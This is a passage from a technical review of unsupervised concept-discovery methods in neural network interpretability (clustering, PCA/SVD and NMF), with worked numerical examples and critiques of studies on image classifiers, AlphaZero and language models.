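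Three annotators looked at 279 of the clusters from the last layer and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Their standard was fairly lenient, since a shared prefix was enough to make a cluster meaningful. Some clusters were finer than any standard grammatical category. For example, decimal numbers used as percentages and those used for sums of money formed separate clusters that were neighbours in the hierarchy. Another cluster grouped "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny" with "Moms" and "Granny", and it included the word "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that didn't mention gender. The annotators also judged 142 of 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters meaningful when merged.

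The hierarchical method must store the distance between every pair of tokens, which takes about 400 GB for 200,000 tokens. Dalvi and colleagues therefore cut a sample of about 5 million tokens down to 210,000, discarding function words, words that appeared only once and words that appeared more than ten times. Hawasly and colleagues tested whether k-means could replace the hierarchical method. They used a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech, such as plural nouns, and counted a cluster as a match if at least 95% of its words had the same label.

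| Method | Tokens | Clusters matching a label | Labels found | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 450 GB |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | not given |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 14 GB |

K-means did at least as well on the same tokens, and it could also process the full dataset. Keeping more data also helped with Llama-2, a larger model not specially trained on parts of speech. When Hawasly and colleagues removed the rarest and most frequent words, which halved the data, the share of labels that k-means found fell from 56% to 29%. The measure rewards only grammatical categories, so a cluster of football words that mixed nouns and verbs would count as a failure.

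*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* uses k-means with 350 clusters, a number chosen after the elbow method showed no clear elbow. Dalvi and colleagues also could not find a suitable number of clusters with the elbow method or silhouette scores. The clusters in the code models include access modifiers ("public", "private", "protected") and mathematical functions ("abs", "max", "floor"). A language model named the clusters, but without seeing the surrounding code, it labelled "<" an opening bracket where the symbol restricted a type.

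*ConceptX* (2022) is a tool for annotating the clusters, and *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) applies the hierarchical method to models after further training on a task. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the clusters to explain individual predictions. The code study adapts this idea by finding the tokens that contributed most to a prediction and showing the user the cluster each one belongs to. For example, a highlighted "<" can appear in a cluster of comparison operators or in a cluster of opening tags from PHP, a web programming language, which shows the user how the model represents it. In a user study on identifying programming languages, adding clusters improved people's understanding by 37 percentage points over highlighted tokens alone.

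The most recent of these studies, *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, keeps the nearest-centre rule but first passes the activations through a small network trained together with the centres. At 500,000 tokens, this method needed 2.5 GB of memory and nine minutes, while k-means needed 17.5 GB and seven minutes. To compare the concepts, the researchers removed each concept's direction from the activations behind a prediction and measured how much the model's confidence changed. For Llama-2 detecting toxic comments, the change was 0.123 with the new method, 0.080 with hierarchical clustering and 0.050 with k-means. For RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, k-means did slightly better than the new method on the same task, with a change of 0.483 compared with 0.466.

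How a concept is removed affects the results of such tests. Some earlier work subtracted the whole centre, which would turn P1 into (3, 1) − (4.5, 1.5) = (−1.5, −0.5), a negative amount of a concept that P1 contains. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) and the 2026 comparison remove only the part of the activations that lies along the centre's direction, which correctly leaves P1 with none of the concept. But this also removes some of what all the inputs share, so the model's confidence may change for reasons unrelated to the concept.

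## How does PCA find concepts, and what do its components mean?

PCA usually starts by subtracting the average activation vector, m, from every row of A. It then finds the direction in which the centred rows differ most. Unlike k-means, which describes an input by its group, PCA describes it by how far it lies from the average along each of a few directions.

Take a vector v of length 1. The amount of v in input i is (aᵢ − m) · v, and the average of its square over all inputs is the variance along v. This equals vᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of neurons varies together. To maximise the variance without letting v grow, *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a standard device for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative of vᵀCv − λ(vᵀv − 1) to zero gives

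Cv = λv.

So v must be an eigenvector of C, a vector that C stretches without turning. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that the variance along v equals its eigenvalue λ, so the best choice is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Repeating the search among directions orthogonal to those already found gives the other eigenvectors, in descending order of variance. The eigenvectors are the principal components, and the first k of them form the columns of V.

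### The lowest possible error

The component with the most variance also leaves the smallest residual. By Pythagoras' theorem, an input's squared distance from the average is the squared amount of v it contains plus its squared distance from the line along v. The total doesn't depend on v, so increasing the first term reduces the second. The Eckart–Young theorem extends this to k components, so no other k-dimensional linear reconstruction has a smaller squared error. With the same k, PCA therefore reconstructs activations at least as well as k-means or NMF.

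Researchers often use singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a matrix A as SΣVᵀ, where S and V have orthogonal columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal. The columns of V are eigenvectors of AᵀA, the squared diagonal entries of Σ are the eigenvalues, and the codes are U = SΣ. If the rows of A are centred, so that their mean is zero, AᵀA is n times the covariance matrix, where n is the number of rows, and SVD and PCA give the same vectors. If the rows aren't centred, the two methods can give quite different vectors.

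### The small example, with and without centring

The average of the four inputs is (3, 3), and their squared distances from it add up to 28. Of this total, 20 lies along (1, −1)/√2, or "eyes minus mouth", and the remaining 8 lies along (1, 1)/√2, or "eyes plus mouth".

| Input | Minus the average | Eyes minus mouth | Eyes plus mouth | Rebuilt from "eyes minus mouth" | Logit | Logit after rebuilding |
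|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (0, −2) | 1.41 | −1.41 | (4, 2) | 5 | 6 |
| P2 | (3, −1) | 2.83 | 1.41 | (5, 1) | 10 | 9 |
| P3 | (−2, 0) | −1.41 | −1.41 | (2, 4) | −1 | 0 |
| P4 | (−1, 3) | −2.83 | 1.41 | (1, 5) | −2 | −3 |

PCA can keep P1 and P2 apart with one component and the average, which k-means couldn't do with two centres. Its error is 8, compared with 10 for k-means. The two k-means centres, (4.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 4.5), lie on the same line as PCA's rebuilt activations, but k-means can only use those two points on it.

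Without centring, the order reverses. The squared activations add up to 100, with 80 along "eyes plus mouth" and 20 along "eyes minus mouth". The change comes entirely from the average, because four copies of (3, 3) add 4 × 18 = 72, all along (1, 1). Rebuilding from the leading vector alone now turns P1 and P3 into (2, 2) and P2 and P4 into (4, 4), which removes the difference between eyes and mouth.

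An analyst who reported only the leading "concept" would therefore give a different answer depending on whether the activations were centred. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, centre the activations so that the components represent the directions of greatest variance. Other researchers apply SVD to the activations without centring them.

### What a low error leaves open

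*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that principal components are the best possible concepts for recovering a network's predictions, but only under assumptions it calls extremely stringent. It also argues that nothing in PCA makes the components meaningful to people, because PCA only minimises reconstruction error.

A component with a large variance doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the prediction. In the uncentred example, "eyes plus mouth" accounts for 80% of the squared activations, but one unit of it raises the logit by only 0.71, while one unit of "eyes minus mouth" raises it by 2.12.

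Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this also happens in real networks. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, they decomposed the activations of seven language models using SVD and three other methods. They gave each concept vector a weight between 0 and 1, choosing the weights once to preserve the activations and once to preserve the model's predictions. In both cases, a penalty pushed the weights towards zero.

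| Weights chosen to preserve | Total weight kept | Reconstruction error | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 points |
| Predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 points |

Replacing every activation vector with the average would give an error of 1. A reconstruction can therefore have an error close to 1 and still preserve most predictions, provided it keeps the right directions. The figures are medians over all four methods, so they aren't specific to SVD. Size was still a useful guide, because vectors that contributed more to the activations also tended to have more effect on the model's loss. This is partly because the measure of effect multiplies each vector's contribution by the gradient.

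### Why components are hard to read

Both positive and negative codes on a PCA component can indicate that a feature is present. P4 has a code of −2.83 on "eyes minus mouth", which means a strong mouth, not just an absence of eyes. The sign is arbitrary, since v and −v have the same variance. An analyst who looks only at the images with the highest codes misses what the negative codes represent, and calling the component a "concept" can make them look like a mere lack of that concept.

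The components must also be orthogonal, regardless of the directions the network uses. All four inputs are multiples of (3, 1) or (1, 3), but these vectors are 53 degrees apart, so PCA can't return both. The constraint can also split a concept. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) applied PCA to the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. For basketball pictures, PCA needed separate vectors to cover a varied but coherent concept such as colourful shirts. It did better on golden retrievers, which look more alike, but still found two directions for the nose.

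One argument for orthogonality applies when concepts are independent. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) considers detectors for "car" and "red". If their vectors are less than 90 degrees apart, some patches that count as cars will automatically count as red. But the argument concerns the vectors used to detect concepts, and PCA also forces the vectors used to reconstruct activations from those concepts to be orthogonal. Nor does the argument cover related concepts such as "car" and "car wheel", where a patch can reasonably count as both. Fel and colleagues expect the constraint to suit a dataset of many classes better than a single class, because a network tends to pack one class's activations closely together in its last layer.

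Studying one class at a time can also cause PCA to miss what all the pictures share. If every picture in the dog class shows a dog's head, the head contributes nothing to the variance, however much the prediction depends on it. If we add a third neuron to the small example that responds to noses and outputs 4 for every input, its centred value is always 0, so both components have a 0 in the nose position. The nose then appears only in the average, and an explanation that lists just the components leaves it out. Without centring, the leading vector is about (0.53, 0.53, 0.66), which includes the nose but mixes it with the eyes and mouth.

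Finally, unlike k-means, PCA can produce activations that the network never would when it rebuilds an input from a few components. Suppose a new input has activations (9, 0). Rebuilt from the average and "eyes minus mouth", it becomes (7.5, −1.5), but a layer that ends with a ReLU can't output −1.5. In this example, the logit only changes from 18 to 16.5. But in a real network with several layers after the cut, those layers have never received such input, so their response to it may reveal little about how they normally behave.

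### Singular vectors refined by clustering

In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) tried to correct two of these weaknesses, that PCA ignores the prediction and that it forces its components to be orthogonal. They studied a late layer of Inception-V3, the image classifier that Ghorbani and colleagues had used, and averaged each image's activations over all positions. Their method has three steps.

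1. Apply SVD to the activations of images from all 1,000 classes. They describe no centring step.
2. Rank the vectors separately for each class. For each image, multiply the amount of the vector by how quickly the prediction would change if that amount grew. Average the result over the class, subtract the average for other classes, and divide by the standard deviation for those other classes.
3. Take the images with the highest amounts of each top-ranked vector and cluster their activations. Discard very small clusters, and use the centres of the rest as the concept vectors.

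The ranking can compensate for not centring. In the small example, suppose that P1 and P2 belong to the class and P3 and P4 don't. "Eyes plus mouth" adds 3 to the logit on average in both pairs, so it scores 0 despite its 80 units. "Eyes minus mouth" adds 4.5 on average within the class and −4.5 outside it. Dividing the difference of 9 by the standard deviation outside the class, 1.5, gives a score of 6.

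For zebras, the top vector picked out the striped coat, and for bubbles it picked out glossy reflections. The top vector for police vans responded to tyres and police lettering, but also to the chests of dogs. Clustering split it into one vector for the police logo and another for dog fur, and these new vectors are no longer orthogonal. Clustering also split another singular vector into separate vectors for babies, teddy bears and necklaces. Most singular vectors had only one cluster each, whereas individual neurons more often needed splitting.

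Graziani and colleagues then showed 30 people sets of five image regions, four from one concept and one from another. Participants found the odd one out 88% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. More than 91% agreed with the labels other participants gave, though accepting a label is easier than coming up with the same one.

One test of whether the network used the concepts was to blank out the pixels where each concept was strongest. Removing the top concept cut accuracy by at least 80% for nearly 400 classes, and removing five did so for almost all of them. But each concept accounts for about a fifth of the pixels, so removing five could erase most of a picture.

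A second test changed the network instead of the pictures. It set the layer's weights to zero where the concept vectors had their largest entries. For five concepts, this lowered accuracy on 1,000 new images from 76.2% to 67.6%, while zeroing randomly chosen weights lowered it to 73.4%. The random comparison makes this better evidence than the first test. But the test removes whole neurons rather than just the concept's direction, so it also affects other concepts that use those neurons.

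The researchers also looked for problems in the training data by flagging images with unusually high or low amounts of the vectors. The flagged images included a drawing of a weasel that the network classified as a comic book, a blurry safety pin classified as a can opener, and ants on a wooden surface classified as a cliff. One photograph contained both a shovel and a lawnmower, so its single label, "shovel", was incomplete.

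The overall numbers are less impressive than these examples. The method flagged 23% of the training images in the sample, and the network classified 90% of those correctly, compared with 93% of the rest. Accuracy was 92% for images flagged using random directions. On new images, accuracy was 73% for flagged images and 78% for the others, according to *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). Someone checking the flagged images for errors would therefore mostly see images that the network classified correctly.

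### Characters and emotions in language models

*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) applied PCA to token activations from all layers of six language models. Thirty components captured 40–90% of the variance of vectors with about 5,000 entries. The models may still have more than 30 concepts, because every prompt had the model learn a task from examples, and concepts that rarely appear add little to the variance.

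Much of the recent work instead averages the activations first, so that each row represents a character or an emotion. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models answer 240 questions in the role of each of 275 characters. They averaged the activations over each role's answers, centred these averages and ran PCA. The leading component had bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' answers without a role were close to the consultants' end of this component, but nearer the middle of the other leading components.

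The leading component ordered the roles similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The third component differed much more between models, and Lu and colleagues put question marks after their own labels for it. To check their reading of the leading component, they subtracted the average activation over roles from the average for ordinary answers. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the component at the middle layer. Moving activations along this vector, away from the ordinary answers, made the models more willing to take on other characters. The researchers recommend the subtraction over PCA for other models, because the leading component may differ there. The vector found by subtraction also depends on the data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the English version with those for 30 other languages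 and found cosine similarities from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

Studies of emotions also find one clear component, followed by others that are harder to interpret. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense). *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applied PCA to vectors for 171 emotions in a Gemma model. The first component, with 27% of the variance, ranged from "optimistic" and "cheerful" to "terrified". The second ranged from "outraged" and "playful" to "serene" and "depressed". It had 13% of the variance, and the third had 12%. When two components have such similar variances, a small change in the data can replace them with mixtures of the two.

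*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) also found that the first component alone had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, while arousal was spread over several components. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared 21 sets of emotion vectors. Fourteen sets had a component whose correlation with human ratings of valence was above 0.8, but only four had one that matched arousal ratings this well. Each set contained just six emotions, so a few badly placed vectors could change the result.

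PCA worked well in these studies partly because the researchers had already chosen what would vary. Emotion vectors should differ mainly in emotion, so the largest contrast among them is likely to be an emotional one. Ordinary text varies in many other ways. When Lu and colleagues applied their role components to ordinary chat responses, the components accounted for only 19–34% of the variance.

PCA has a weaker record at finding or controlling specific concepts. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at detecting concepts and steering models. PCA did better than SAEs in some tests of locating information inside a model, but still generally worse than simple methods trained on labelled examples.

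PCA is also useful for plotting activations without interpreting the individual components. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) inserted concept vectors at one of ten positions in a prompt and plotted the final token's activations along three components. The points overlapped in the earlier layers, but at a certain layer they separated into ten clusters, one for each position. Rotating the plot's axes would not change the distances between the clusters.

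## How does non-negative matrix factorisation find concepts?

A PCA component can have negative entries, and an input can contain a negative amount of it. NMF forbids both. A concept vector can only raise activations, and an input contains either some amount of a concept or none. The method looks for the matrices U and V that minimise

½‖A − UVᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and "≥ 0" applies to every entry. This is the objective in *CRAFT*, and the factor ½ only makes the derivatives tidier.

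### Solving for one matrix at a time

Finding the best U and V together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. But if V is fixed, each row of U can be found separately, as the non-negative amounts of the concepts that best rebuild one input. Fel and colleagues point out that this problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The same is true of V when U is fixed, so the standard approach alternates between updating U and updating V.

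1. Choose a non-negative V to start with.
2. Fix V. For each input a, go through the concepts in turn. For concept j, subtract what the other concepts contribute to a, which leaves a remainder r, and set uⱼ = max(0, r · vⱼ / vⱼ · vⱼ). Keep cycling through the concepts until the amounts stop changing.
3. Fix U. For each concept j, subtract what the other concepts contribute to every input, which leaves a remainder rᵢ for input i. Set vⱼ to Σᵢ uᵢⱼrᵢ / Σᵢ uᵢⱼ², replacing any negative entries with zero. Again, keep cycling until nothing changes.
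4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Each step is ordinary least squares, except that it replaces negative numbers with zero. Neither step can increase the error, so the procedure settles at a local minimum, which may not be the best solution overall.

In the small example, suppose V starts with the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2). For P1 = (3, 1), the best amount of the first vector is (3 × 2 + 1 × 1)/5 = 1.4. The remainder is (0.2, −0.4), and its dot product with (1, 2) is −0.6, so least squares would give a negative amount of the second vector. NMF sets that amount to zero. P2 contains 2.8 of the first vector and none of the second. By symmetry, P3 and P4 contain 1.4 and 2.8 of the second vector and none of the first. The total squared error is now 2.

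Step 3 then changes the first vector to

(1.4 × (3, 1) + 2.8 × (6, 2)) / (1.4² + 2.8²) = (2.14, 0.71),

which is (3, 1) divided by 1.4. The second vector becomes (1, 3) divided by 1.4, and the error falls to zero. Multiplying a concept vector by 1.4 and dividing its codes by 1.4 leaves UVᵀ unchanged, so we can write the solution with whole numbers.

| Input | Activations | Amount of (3, 1) | Amount of (1, 3) | Logit after rebuilding |
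|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (3, 1) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| P2 | (6, 2) | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| P3 | (1, 3) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| P4 | (2, 6) | 0 | 2 | −2 |

These codes distinguish P1 from P2, which two k-means centres couldn't do, and PCA couldn't have returned these two vectors. The exact fit isn't a reason to prefer NMF to PCA, because two PCA components also reconstruct four points in a plane exactly. Non-negative pairs other than (3, 1) and (1, 3) can do so too.

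### Why forbidding subtraction gives parts

The usual argument for NMF comes from a 1999 paper by Lee and Seung. As Shafran and colleagues summarise it, excluding negative numbers makes a method more likely to describe things as sums of parts, and people tend to find parts easy to interpret. In images, the parts can be eyes and noses.

The uncentred vectors from the PCA section rebuild P1 as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), which first adds too much mouth and then removes the excess. NMF cannot remove an excess, so a concept is only useful for inputs that contain everything in it. For example, a vector for a whole face would not help rebuild a picture that shows only an eye.

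If a neuron outputs 0 for some input, an exact reconstruction can only use concepts whose vectors also have a 0 for that neuron. Many layers end with a ReLU, which produces a lot of zeros, so each concept vector tends to involve a small group of neurons, and each input's reconstruction tends to use few concepts. For photographs that a network labelled "chain saw", Fel and colleagues found six concepts that they interpreted as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

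This tendency is not guaranteed. Barez and colleagues list as a weakness that NMF doesn't explicitly encourage sparsity, and its objective has no term that favours zeros. In the small example, none of the activations are zero, and neither vector the algorithm found contains a zero. The vector (3, 1) is mostly eyes with some mouth, because eyes never appear without a mouth in these four inputs. If two parts always occur together in fixed proportions, separating them does not improve NMF's objective.

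NMF also suits ReLU layers because its reconstructions are never negative, so the head never receives the impossible negative values that PCA sometimes produces. This doesn't make the reconstructions more accurate. For the new input (9, 0), the nearest non-negative mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 3) is 2.7 × (3, 1) = (8.1, 2.7), which gives a logit of 13.5. The true logit is 18, and PCA's reconstruction gave 16.5 despite containing an impossible −1.5.

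### Factorising every position

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published by Olah and colleagues in the online journal *Distill* in 2018, introduced NMF to the interpretation of image classifiers. According to Zhang and colleagues, it presented an interface that displays what a network computes for a given image, with NMF as one of several ways to group the activations. Zhang and colleagues developed the idea into ICE, a method for explaining whole classes.

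ICE learns V from the last convolutional layer's activations at every position in the images of one class. For a new image, it keeps V fixed and solves only for the codes, which are the amounts of each concept at each position in the grid. The amounts for one concept form a small map of where it appears, and their average is the amount of that concept in the whole image. To show people what a concept means, Zhang and colleagues pick the images with the highest averages, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, and highlight the areas above 0.5.

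Many classifiers average the last convolutional layer over its positions and then apply a single linear map. In these classifiers, one unit of a concept v always changes the logit by v · w, where w contains the weights for the class. In the small example, this gives 5 for (3, 1) and −1 for (1, 3), as before. The rest of the logit comes from the constant b and the residual, so an analyst can check how much the concepts leave out. At an earlier layer, the effect varies between images, so ICE uses an average derivative instead.

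Zhang and colleagues compare the three methods using a drawing much like the small example, with "mouth" on one axis and "eyes" on the other. K-means finds sensible directions, but it may need several clusters for one direction if some inputs contain more of the concept than others. One of the PCA axes points towards negative values, which mean nothing after a ReLU. NMF needs just one vector for each direction. They use the drawing to explain why participants in a study matched image regions to NMF concepts more accurately than to PCA components. The drawing assumes that concepts are directions with non-negative amounts, as NMF does, so it can't show that real activations have this structure.

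### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

In CRAFT, each row contains the activations averaged over all positions in a random crop, rather than the activations at a single position. After finding V, CRAFT can find the amounts for any new crop or whole image by running only step 2 of the algorithm.

The results depend on the layer. A network packs each class's activations together near its output, which can merge different concepts into one whose crops have no obvious common theme. Fel and colleagues split such a concept by running the factorisation again at an earlier layer, using only the 10% of crops that contain the most of it. The new concept vectors are its sub-concepts, which the analyst can split again in the same way. ACE and ICE already do one step of this when they take a class, which is a group of images that the network puts together at its output, and split it at an earlier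 layer.

Thirty-six machine learning experts and 37 people without expertise in computer vision took part in two experiments testing whether sub-concepts are easier to understand. In the first, participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one from a different concept.

| Participants | Correct for concepts | Correct for sub-concepts | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
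| Experts | 70.2% | 74.8% | 0.18 |
| Non-experts | 61.1% | 67.0% | 0.043 |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the original concepts were already fairly coherent. Splitting them improves coherence only slightly, and the experts' results are compatible with no improvement.

In the second experiment, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with its concept or with its sub-concept. Both groups of participants chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. But a sub-concept is a narrower set of crops that includes the one shown, so its other members should resemble that crop more closely even if the split has no particular meaning.

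### Finding where a concept appears

Because CRAFT averages over positions, it doesn't produce maps like ICE's. Fel and colleagues instead calculate how much the amount of a concept would change if each pixel changed. There is already an efficient way to calculate how pixels affect activations, but there is no simple formula for how activations affect the amounts, because a solver finds the amounts by repeated adjustment.

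One shortcut is to allow negative amounts, which can then be calculated with a formula. For the input (9, 0) in the small example, the formula gives 3.375 of the vector (3, 1) and −1.125 of (1, 3), whereas NMF gives 2.7 and 0. A heatmap based on the shortcut would therefore explain different amounts from those NMF produces.

The solution in *CRAFT* relies on the conditions that hold once the solver has finished. Each amount is either positive, in which case no small change to it would reduce the error, or zero, in which case raising it wouldn't reduce the error. We can write these conditions as a set of equations F(u, a) = 0, where u includes some auxiliary variables that keep track of which amounts are at zero. If the activations a change slightly, u has to change in a way that keeps F at zero. The implicit function theorem then gives

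∂u/∂a = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a.

This needs only the final solution, not the steps that led to it. Near (9, 0), the amount of concept 2 stays at zero, so the amount of concept 1 is (3 × eyes + 1 × mouth)/10, with derivatives 0.3 and 0.1. Near (4, 4), which contains one unit of each concept, the derivatives for concept 1 are 3/8 and −1/8, the entries of the reading vector r₁ that measures concept 1 without interference from concept 2. So the reading vector in NMF depends on which other concepts the input contains.

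This link lets most existing heatmap techniques produce a separate map for each concept. For the chain saw photographs, one map highlights the engine and another the blade. Some techniques cover parts of the image and measure what changes, without using derivatives. They only need to solve for the amounts again each time they cover a different part.

### Do the explanations help people?

CRAFT ranks its concepts by their effect on the prediction, which it measures with Sobol indices. Fel and colleagues tested the whole method on a benchmark that some of them had helped create. Participants study images with the network's predictions and an explanation of each prediction, then try to predict the network's output for new images. The "utility" of the explanation is their accuracy over three sessions divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations.

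The benchmark has three tasks. In one, the network distinguishes huskies from wolves but has a bias that participants should discover. In another, it classifies leaves using features that untrained people find hard to see. The last task is to understand why a network confuses red foxes and kit foxes.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
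| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For huskies, people who saw the full explanations predicted the network's output correctly 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those without explanations. For leaves, the full method did only slightly better than the best heatmaps. For foxes, no method helped, and people did worse with CRAFT (52%) than without any explanation (60%).

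CRAFT did better than ACE in all three tasks, but we can't tell whether using NMF instead of k-means was the reason, because CRAFT and ACE also cut up images and rank concepts differently.

### Chess positions in AlphaZero

A network trained on labelled photographs might learn human concepts only because people chose the classes. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, mostly looked for known chess concepts using detectors trained on labelled positions. They added NMF because those detectors can only find concepts already on the researchers' list.

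The network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 non-negative numbers for each square of the board. McGrath and colleagues made each square a row of the matrix, as ICE does with each location in an image, so 10,000 chess positions gave 640,000 rows. They extracted 36 concept vectors from each block, or 720 in all, and showed on the board how much of each vector was present at each square.

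Some of the results were easy to interpret. One vector in the first block marked squares that the player's pieces could reach by moving up to three squares diagonally towards the upper right. Each step of the network's calculation combines information only from neighbouring squares, so it needs several blocks to work out longer moves. A vector in the third block seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would be useful for judging exchanges. Another appeared to mark good moves for the player. In one position, it had a high value on a square where the player could capture an undefended queen.

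McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the vectors in the later blocks. They suggest that 36 may be the wrong number, or that a concept may be too complex to understand without reference to earlier blocks. The numbers for a square may also no longer describe that square. The network's design encourages them to but doesn't enforce it, and if they don't, a drawing of them on the board means little.

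The vectors the researchers could explain also need further testing. Their interpretations held in most of a random sample of positions, but they consider an interpretation definitive only after quantitative tests, ideally ones that change the input. The study shows that NMF can find recognisable concepts in a network that never learned from people, although it was least successful in the later blocks, which are closest to the network's choice of move.

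### Activations with negative values

Activations in transformers are often negative, and NMF can't rebuild negative numbers, so its best approximation to −2 is 0. One could make all the activations positive first, but Barez and colleagues warn that such preprocessing may distort the structure the analyst wants to find. Researchers therefore mostly use semi-NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan introduced in 2010. Semi-NMF still requires non-negative codes, so an input can't contain a negative amount of a concept, but the concept vectors can have entries of either sign. Yun and colleagues applied a similar method to BERT in 2021.

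Semi-NMF also alternates between two steps. Without a restriction on V, ordinary least squares gives the best V directly:

V ← AᵀU(UᵀU + λI)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable. The step for U multiplies each entry by a correction factor:

U ← U ⊙ √( ([AV]₊ + U[VᵀV]₋) / ([AV]₋ + U[VᵀV]₊) ).

Here ⊙ and the division work entry by entry. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X, [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries, and both replace the rest with 0. The factor is never negative, so U can't become negative. An amount in U grows when its factor is above 1 and shrinks when its factor is below 1.

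For P1 with the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3), suppose we start from one unit of each. The products AV and UVᵀV are (10, 6) and (16, 16). Neither has negative entries, so the factors are √(10/16) = 0.79 and √(6/16) = 0.61. Both amounts shrink, the second more than the first. Repeating the step brings them closer to the right answer, (1, 0).

Allowing negative entries in V weakens the argument about parts, because one concept can cancel what another adds to a neuron, as in PCA. Shafran and colleagues believe that semi-NMF keeps the interpretability of NMF, but they also impose sparsity directly. At each training step, they keep only the largest 1% of entries in each concept vector, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, this setting mostly gave better results than keeping 5% or 10%.

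### Groups of neurons in language models

Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to a transformer's MLPs, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention. Each neuron has its own fixed vector, which it adds to the layer's output in proportion to its activation. A sparse concept vector therefore identifies a small group of neurons that are active together, and what the group adds to the output can be calculated from the network's weights. SAEs usually learn their directions from scratch, without tying them to particular neurons.

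The dataset was small, with ten sentences about each of 20 concepts, all written by a language model. The researchers extracted between 100 and 400 vectors from the tokens in these 200 sentences. One of the vectors in Llama-3.1-8B corresponded to the word "resonate", another to implementing or establishing something, and a third to historical documents.

To test such labels, a language model described each concept from its strongest tokens, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. More than three quarters of the vectors matched the fitting sentences better than the others. The results were similar to or better than those of large public SAEs, and better than those of 100-feature SAEs trained on the same sentences.

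In the steering test, the researchers gave the model the words "I think that" and strengthened one concept while it continued the text. For each concept, they tried seven strengths in both directions and generated eight continuations each time. Another language model scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept and for how fluent they were. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low. The researchers counted only the best setting for each concept.

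Semi-NMF did better than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation of neutral sentences from that of sentences about the concept. The scores were still low. In Llama-3.1-8B, semi-NMF's average ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in the best one, out of a maximum of 2.

The comparison may also have been unfair to SAEs. Shafran and colleagues admit that their own SAEs were unstable when trained on so little data. The public SAEs were trained on much more text, but the test used 100 of their features chosen at random. The semi-NMF vectors came from sentences written to illustrate specific concepts, which may have made the vectors easier to describe and steer with.

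The study's more distinctive finding is that concepts share neurons. Shafran and colleagues found that the vectors for the seven days of the week had a core group of neurons in common, while each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, strengthening the core group raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Strengthening one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by between 0.5 (Tuesday) and 4.5 (Thursday), and lowered almost all the others. Thursday's neurons also raised Wednesday's logit, and Saturday's raised Sunday's, but these were the only increases among the 42 effects on other days. A circular arrangement of the days could explain these exceptions, since both involve neighbouring days. But the common core is what we would expect if the network builds "Thursday" by adding something specific to a general concept of a day.

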